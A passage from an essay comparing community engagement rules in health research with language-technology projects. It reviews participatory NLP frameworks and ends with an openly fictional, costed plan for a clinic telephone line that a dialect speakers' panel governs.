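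That infrastructure might not be very expensive. A paid panel and one full-time local post could cost about $70,000 a year, so 500 language communities could have them for $35 million a year. That is a lot of money for a charity, but not for a company that builds data centres. The panels would still have no power unless the company also agreed to act on their decisions.

*Participatory AI* (2025) cites Masakhane as evidence that participatory research can scale. Masakhane's members built many separate systems, so its success is good evidence for spreading the work among many groups but provides little evidence about whether a crowd can direct a single model.

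### Who can insist on engagement

Health researchers often engage communities because they are required to. Under the 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), researchers should give the ethics committee a community engagement plan that states who will do what, when, and with what resources. They should also settle in advance who will decide if they and the community cannot agree. The community cannot insist on changes that would ruin the science, but the researchers may have to abandon the study.

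The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of medical research ethics, in 1964. The changes it made in 2024 include calls for community engagement, according to the WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*. The WMA now wants researchers to engage meaningfully with participants and their communities, starting before the research begins.

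These documents depend mainly on the governments, universities and journals that adopt them to take effect, and it is easier for a committee to check that a plan exists than to check whether anybody listened. Committees also disagree about what they should review. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian project that uses health records to predict diabetes. A hospital's ethics board decided that the project's workshop with patients did not count as research on human participants, although a university board reviewed and approved the wider project.

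Funders can require community-based participatory research (CBPR) projects, as they did at six American children's health centres, but they can also withdraw their support. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health cancelled many grants, many of them on health disparities, and in August the Supreme Court let cancellations go ahead while a legal challenge continued. A partnership that depended on such a grant could lose its staff at short notice, whatever it had promised its community.

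Language technology has few equivalents even of these imperfect rules. A university team that records speakers will usually need ethical approval, but committees tend to look at risks to each speaker and may not ask about risks to the group. A company that trains a model on web text rarely has to show anyone an engagement plan. Some NLP conferences ask researchers to complete an ethics checklist, but only after the work is finished. In *COACT*, a roadmap for building language AI with communities, Petti, Claus and colleagues suggest that rules such as the European Union's AI Act may encourage participation because they increasingly emphasise inclusion. A general emphasis on inclusion is much weaker than a committee's power to reject a project.

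Organisations that pay for language technology could set stronger requirements without waiting for a new law. A health service that buys a speech recogniser can demand error rates for each dialect, evidence that patients helped choose the tests, and the right to cancel. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend that research funders consult communities when designing grants and choosing reviewers, allow time to build relationships, and pay community partners directly. Researchers at the workshop said the US National Science Foundation had a system for funding students but placed more restrictions on paying community partners.

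Such rules could produce the same paperwork that Folayan and Peterson criticised in HIV trials. A funder could reduce that risk by releasing the second year's money only after the community partner confirms that the team has kept its promises. The partner would need guaranteed pay either way, because otherwise it would have a strong reason to give that confirmation even if the team had broken them.

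### Whether the company needs the community

Governments and charities pay for much health research, whereas companies own most of the leading language models. A company has to consider its shareholders, and Suresh and colleagues point out that an advisory board may criticise it in public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts in public engagement. It found that people in commercial AI labs who use participatory methods see them as a way to make their technologies benefit society, which is a decent motive but doesn't commit the company to sharing control.

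Industry has a large influence on health research too. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) argues that private sponsors treat research as an investment and rarely ask for a systematic check of whether anyone needs it. It cites a finding that only 18 per cent of diabetes trials had a main outcome of direct importance to patients, such as strokes or loss of sight. Researchers often prefer measures that are quicker to collect. Word error rate appeals to engineers for the same reason. A computer can calculate it in seconds, but it doesn't measure whether a caller got the right appointment.

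Commercial ownership doesn't rule out community engagement. Gilead had a practical reason to listen to community members during the lenacapavir trial, because it could not test the injection without women willing to have it. A company that builds a language model often lacks that reason, because it can collect people's words from the web without asking them.

Whether a company still needs something from a community seems to matter more than whether the money is public or private. Speakers have some bargaining power when the company needs recordings that are not online, people to test a product, or a local health service to buy it. They have very little once it has enough data. A community that wants a say should therefore negotiate before it releases its recordings, and a public body that buys language technology can use some of its own bargaining power on the community's behalf.

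Communities can also build more themselves than they could a few years ago. A small team can download a speech model, adapt it with a modest amount of local speech and have a language model write much of the surrounding software. Keegan and his student, for example, needed few recordings for their Māori voice. But the technology doesn't reduce the cost of meetings, interpreters or travel, and someone still has to maintain the system after the student who built it leaves. These advances also help outsiders. A company that needs only a few hours of speech may find them on an old radio website, which would make the community's refusal less effective.

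### Years of contact and months between releases

Partnerships like those in Detroit take years to form. An AI company may release several generations of a model in that time, so an agreement about one generation could be out of date before the partners sign it.

A partnership can avoid this by focusing on things that last longer than a model. Recordings, spelling rules, a list of serious errors and a good test may be useful for a decade. Once a panel has agreed on a test, it could use it to check each new model in about a week. Health researchers already use standing groups this way. The board on the Thai-Myanmar border, for example, did not have to build a new relationship for each study.

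Short projects can also produce something useful. *REConnect* (Damian, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) analyses 26 software projects in which students at a Canadian university worked with communities for between four months and three years. One produced a tool for reviving an Indigenous language, and another a system for coordinating blood donations in rural Nepal. The paper recommends building trust, creating the software together and enabling users to bring about change themselves. Damian and colleagues drew these principles from their own programme and checked them with four representatives of its community partners. The projects are therefore encouraging examples, but not proof that four months can replace several years.

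Users don't always need rapid releases, just as a doctor would not want a drug's formula to change every month. A clinic can keep the same speech recogniser for a year, which is easier if the model runs on the clinic's own computers than if a supplier can withdraw it.

Delay also harms people if the present system is bad. A team should not make patients struggle with it for two years while a panel discusses spelling. The team can make small repairs immediately, such as adding a button that connects the caller to a person, and negotiate the decisions that would be hard to reverse.

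The analogy with health research works fairly well for a speech recogniser that serves one dialect and has a public funder willing to wait for results, but badly for a general model whose maker needs nothing from the speakers. Most published procedures for community engagement suit projects like the recogniser.

### What the published procedures add

*Toward Community-Based Natural Language Processing (CBNLP)* (Pillai, Griffin and colleagues, 2023) applies the five levels of participation used in public health, from informing to empowering, to each of five stages of an NLP project: choosing data, labelling it, choosing a model, training and testing it, and releasing it. A team can use the resulting 25-box table to give people more say at one stage than at another, and to record how much they have at each. In labelling, for instance, speakers could settle disagreements between labellers.

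Patients can also help decide which mistakes a system should avoid. If a system searches messages to a clinic for signs of depression, researchers may want high sensitivity, meaning that it finds as many depressed people as possible. Patients may care more about specificity, meaning few false alarms, if every alarm leads to an unexpected phone call. Pillai and colleagues add that community members who read distressing material need the same protection as research participants.

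The table starts with data, so it omits the choice of problem, although Pillai and colleagues tell teams in the text to agree on that first. It also includes a community vote on which model to use. Most patients would gain little from voting between two neural networks. The team could give them a real choice by asking whether they would accept slower answers to keep their recordings inside the clinic. Pillai and colleagues offered a viewpoint and did not test the method.

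Petti and colleagues cover more of a project's life, dividing it into planning, fieldwork, development, deployment and maintenance. They add an explicit decision at the end of fieldwork on whether to build anything. At that stage, the partners also agree, preferably in writing, on who will own the data. The maintenance stage is just as useful, because grants usually end while the software is new, before the faults appear. Petti and colleagues want the partners to plan from the start who will pay for repairs and who will learn to make them.

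The decision on whether to build belongs to all the "stakeholders", who may include government bodies, businesses and funders as well as speakers. This is a weakness, because the speakers could be outvoted if each stakeholder had a vote. Petti and colleagues say elsewhere that researchers should not develop technology when people don't want it, which would be clearer as a rule. They developed the roadmap from publications in English and their own experience, without direct participation by the communities concerned, and present it as a starting point for testing.

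The Canadian diabetes project adds a meeting with patients, but it also shows how easily a project team can outnumber them. Its researchers had already built one model to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes and another to predict its complications. In May 2024 they held a 90-minute workshop in Peel, an Ontario region where diabetes is common. The 30 people present included six patients and carers, two representatives of community organisations, 12 members of the project team and three people from its funder. The patients, carers and community representatives each received a gift card worth 150 Canadian dollars.

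The team had found ten principles of engagement in earlier papers, and 23 people ranked them. The top six were trust, equity, accountability, transparency, codesign and value alignment, meaning that the tool should serve the community's values. Empowerment and power sharing were not in the top six. At least eight of the 23 voters must have come from the project team or its funder, because only 15 other people were in the room. Abejirinde and colleagues do not report the patients' votes separately, so it is unclear whether patients alone would have produced the same ranking.

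The researchers acknowledge that patients had no part in defining the problem or developing the models, and plan a community advisory group for the next stages. The participants' practical suggestions are more useful than the ranking. They wanted regular monitoring, an obligation to act on complaints, and one permanent arrangement for the region instead of a new engagement exercise for every project. One participant wanted no "points of no return", so that people could reverse a decision. That is possible during most of a software project, as long as nobody has published the recordings.

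### An invented project: a telephone line that understands the dialect

This project is fictional, and so are its figures. In a rural region, 60,000 people speak a minority dialect. The three local clinics have an automatic telephone line for appointments, which often misunderstands older callers. Residents have already ranked their difficulties with language and put this one first. A public health charity gives a university and a local speakers' association $577,000 for two years:

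| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| An engineer and a half-time linguist at the university | $310,000 |
| Two half-time coordinators, who speak the dialect and work for the association | $100,000 |
| Upkeep for three years after the project | $60,000 |
| A panel of 12 speakers: 20 meetings at $120 each, plus $30 for travel or childcare | $36,000 |
| Computing and telephone equipment | $25,000 |
| Transcription: 800 hours of work at $25 | $20,000 |
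| A lawyer for the association | $15,000 |
| Recording: 200 speakers at $40 | $8,000 |
| Test calls: 60 patients at $50 | $3,000 |

People at open meetings in four districts elect two panel members per district. The coordinators recruit four more people who tend not to attend such meetings: a housebound patient, a night-shift worker, a teenager and a man whose speech changed after a stroke.

| Months | What happens | Who decides |
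|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Residents elect the panel, and the coordinators ask callers what goes wrong. Nobody records speech for training. | Residents choose the eight elected members |
| 4–6 | The engineer demonstrates existing recognisers, including their mistakes. The team and the panel draft an agreement. | Both sides must agree on the text |
| End of 6 | Vote on whether to build | The panel alone |
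| 7–12 | 200 speakers record half an hour each, and local people transcribe it | The panel decides on spelling and on which groups to record. Each speaker can withdraw. |
| 13–18 | Training and testing | The engineer chooses the methods, and the panel decides which errors are serious |
| End of 18 | Vote on release | The panel alone |
| 19–22 | Trial at one clinic, with a receptionist still available | The clinic or the panel can suspend it |
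| 23–24 | The team reports at open meetings and hands over the system | The association decides on later uses |

The team builds the recogniser only if at least eight of the panel's 12 members vote yes in month six. Before the vote, the coordinators read the draft agreement aloud in all four districts so that the elected members know what their neighbours think.

The funder and the university have made sure that nobody's income depends on how the panel votes. If the panel votes no, the university has promised the engineer and the linguist other work, and the coordinators will keep their jobs. The panel will also keep its 14 remaining meetings, because members would otherwise lose $1,680 each by voting no. They would oversee another solution, with $348,500 left to fund it. That would pay for a dialect-speaking receptionist at each of the three clinics for a little over three years, at $35,000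 a year each. The recogniser would cost only $20,000 a year to maintain after the project, but a receptionist can calm a frightened caller, so the panel could reasonably choose either.

Suppose ten members vote to build. The association keeps the recordings on its own server, and the engineer works on them there. She starts from a model she can download, so no supplier can take it away later. If a speaker withdraws after the release, the association deletes that speaker's recordings. At the next quarterly update, the engineer replaces the model with one trained without them, and nobody else has a copy of the old version.

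The agreement also sets the test for release. Sixty patients make ten calls each, and at least 95 per cent of the calls must end with the right appointment or a transfer to a person. No age group may fall below 90 per cent. The line may transfer at most a quarter of the calls, because otherwise it could pass the test by transferring everyone. The team may release a recogniser only if it passes, and even then the panel can refuse. The engineer may publish the results either way. Panel members can correct errors in her paper and add a comment, but they cannot block publication.

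In month 14 a large company releases a general model that works in the dialect. The patients make the same test calls to both systems, and the company's gets 97 per cent right while the local one gets 93. The engineer would like to keep working on her recogniser, partly because she has a paper to finish. But the panel decides, and it has to weigh better accuracy against sending callers' voices to the company and relying on its prices. It votes to use the company's model for a year, on condition that the company does not keep the calls. The association keeps its recordings, and the engineer spends the remaining months bringing the local recogniser up to the agreed standard, so that the clinics can switch to it if the company changes its terms.
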